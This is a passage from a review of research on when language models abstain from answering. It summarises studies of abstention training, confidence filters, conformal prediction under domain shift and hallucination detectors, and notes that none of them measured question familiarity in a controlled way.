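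Suppose c is 0.4 and a model abstains 99% of the time and answers correctly 1% of the time. Doubling its correct answers to 2% would raise the average reward by only 0.006, but it would raise the new quantity by 0.42, because the change in a logarithm depends on the proportional change in its input. With this method, the 1.7-billion-parameter model got 21% of its training problems right and abstained on 58%.

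The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters at five values of c, each with its own instruction. Between the two extremes, "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer" and "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", AIME errors fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by 3.1 points.

This is a large improvement, but the model still guessed too often for its target of 0.8, which calls for fewer than a fifth of its answers to be wrong. It got at most 20.9% of the problems right at the optimistic setting, and therefore at most 17.8% at the careful one, so at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. The new objective may be partly responsible, because it permits some guessing below the target. If a model would solve a problem on 10% of attempts and could choose only how often to try, it would maximize the new objective by trying about 22% of the time, but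 the original reward by never trying.

The careful setting scored 0.677 on AbstentionBench, also beating the 0.590 of Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size, although the effect varied between the 20 datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers looked for an exact phrase in their own model's responses but used a model to judge the responses of Qwen's instruction-tuned model. The training also encouraged the model to abstain on answerable questions that were too hard for it, which AbstentionBench penalises. The Minesweeper results don't show transfer to a new kind of task, because the researchers trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model on that game.

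None of these tests varied familiarity in a controlled way. AIME problems are difficult, but a model's training data may include much similar mathematics. The results show that training can replace many errors with abstentions. They don't show that abstentions would increase at the right rate as questions moved from railway stations to less familiar subjects such as rural chapels.

### Does a confidence filter transfer?

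Developers can add a filter that withholds doubtful answers instead of training the model to abstain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tested whether a filter adjusted on one dataset still works on another. They used Qwen3 14B and gave it no documents to consult.

One filter used P(True), the model's rating of its own answer, adjusted on 500 TriviaQA questions with known answers. The other used a learned selector, a version of the model trained on 8,000 of its earlier TriviaQA answers to predict which were right. The researchers then applied both to 500 Google queries from Natural Questions without further adjustment. The table averages results for confidence targets of 0.65 and 0.85, and "wrong" means the share of given answers that were incorrect.

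| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: answered | Natural Questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

All three methods abstained more on the second dataset, but a much larger share of their remaining answers was wrong. The selector cut the number of answers by more than two thirds, yet its selective risk nearly tripled. At a target of 0.65, 45.7% of its answers to the Google queries were wrong. Answering scores better than abstaining only if fewer than 35% of answers are wrong, so the selector would have scored better by abstaining on every query.

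The selector could still rank answers fairly well. Its score for separating right answers from wrong ones fell only from 0.852 to 0.787, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The main failure was that the confidence levels were too high for the new questions. Readjusting them would require questions from the new domain with known answers. Benchmark writers have such questions, but someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure town usually doesn't.

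The second dataset may not have been less familiar to the model. Min and colleagues found that more than half of the Google queries they examined had several plausible answers, so ambiguity could account for some of the errors. Others were acceptable answers that exact match had marked wrong. Terven and colleagues found 40 of these among the 150 responses they reviewed from both datasets. After they corrected these grades, the selector's average score on the Google queries was no longer clearly below that of always abstaining.

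They also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors, but none of the variations they compared in 12 runs produced a consistent improvement. Part of the difficulty resembles the collapse that Arora and colleagues describe. If none of the sampled responses to a question is an abstention, raising the target lowers every reward by the same amount, so the model learns nothing from the change.

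### Why guarantees fail under shift

Conformal prediction returns a set of a model's possible answers that should contain the correct one at least, say, 90% of the time. This mathematical guarantee depends on the test questions resembling earlier ones.

Suppose we have 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers. We score each question as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. We then sort the scores and find the 90th lowest, which might be 0.7. For a new question, we form a set of every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct option. The 90% chance holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will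 then be large.

If the new questions are about obscure chapels, the model will probably assign less probability to the correct options, so the scores will be higher. If 30% of the scores exceed 0.7, the sets will contain the correct option only 70% of the time. We couldn't detect this without knowing the correct answers.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how often a cut-off set on one subject fails on another. They divided MMLU into 17 subjects and tested all 272 ordered pairs on 16 open models from older families such as Llama 2 and Falcon. With a target of 90%, every model fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

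Giving more weight to the earlier questions whose embeddings most resembled the new ones improved the results. The sets of answer options contained the correct one more often, especially where the ordinary method had done worst, and were only modestly larger. A larger set is a partial form of abstention, since a set with one option is a definite answer and a set with every option is equivalent to "I don't know".

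The adjusted method guarantees only 90% minus a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between the two domains. Nobody can calculate this gap without the answers to the new questions. It should be small if questions with similar embeddings produce similar scores, but that is doubtful for rare facts, which embeddings often fail to distinguish from well-known ones. The method also needs a batch of questions from the new domain, and Lin and colleagues tested it only on multiple choice.

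### Detectors trained on one dataset

A hallucination detector estimates whether an answer is false, so it could also decide when a system should abstain. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one of six datasets and tested them on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. The models were versions of Llama and Qwen3 with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

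SAPLMA, a widely used probe for detecting hallucinations, averaged only 0.57 to 0.58 on datasets it wasn't trained on, little better than guessing. The perplexity of the answer, which requires no training, did better, scoring between 0.60 and 0.64.

Deng and colleagues' own method, SpikeScore, continues the conversation for 20 turns with follow-up prompts. SAPLMA scores every reply, and SpikeScore records the sharpest rise and fall:

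largest value of |next score − 2 × current score + previous score|

SpikeScore is based on the idea that a model is more likely to contradict itself after a false answer than after a true one. Three consecutive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives zero. On the unseen datasets, SpikeScore averaged between 0.75 and 0.79, compared with about 0.74 to 0.75 for the best competing method. The improvement was clear for two of the four models and very small for the others.

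These figures measure only how well a detector ranks answers. To use SpikeScore for abstention, developers would have to choose a cut-off in advance. The results on the Google queries show that a cut-off can fail on a new dataset even when the ranking remains accurate. The six datasets also differ more in task than in familiarity. A model may have seen far more simple arithmetic than obscure trivia, so moving from trivia to arithmetic could bring it closer to its training data.

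### Which studies measured distance?

| Study | What varied | Graded measure of familiarity? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Dataset | No | BERT |
| Kang and colleagues | The pretrained model's own errors | Yes, but based on difficulty | Llama 2 7B |
| Brzezinka | Wikipedia page views | Yes | 12 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3 |
| Arora and colleagues (failing gracefully) | Reward, instructions and dataset | No | Qwen3, up to 4B |
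| Terven and colleagues | Dataset | No | Qwen3 14B |
| Lin and colleagues | Subject | Only similarity to earlier questions | 16 older open models |
| Deng and colleagues | Dataset | No | Llama and Qwen3, up to 14B |

Only Brzezinka used a graded measure of familiarity that didn't depend on the tested model's errors. The page-view results concern internal signals, not how often the models abstained. None of the seven studies tested a leading commercial model.

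*Beyond Questions* (2026) compared three more recent models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout, on 600 entities at three levels of popularity, measured by the number of statements about each in the Wikidata database. The effect of popularity varied by model. Llama 4 Scout's behaviour hardly changed, with 51% to 54% of its statements correct at every level. The study measured how many of a model's statements were correct and how many known facts it produced, but it did not count abstentions. Its results therefore don't distinguish a model that left out a fact because it was unsure from one that wrote less for other reasons.

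Other benchmarks, such as AA-Omniscience, count abstentions but don't sort their questions by distance. AA-Omniscience tested the leading models of late 2026, and its results show that these models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer, so there is no reason to expect them all to respond to unfamiliar questions the same way.

It is therefore unknown whether these models mostly abstain or mostly give wrong answers when questions become too unfamiliar for them to answer correctly. It is also unknown whether errors peak on partly familiar subjects. A team could get a rough first answer by taking a benchmark that already counts abstentions and sorting its questions by how often the names in them appear in an open training corpus. But without questions matched for difficulty, the team couldn't tell how much of any change came from unfamiliarity.
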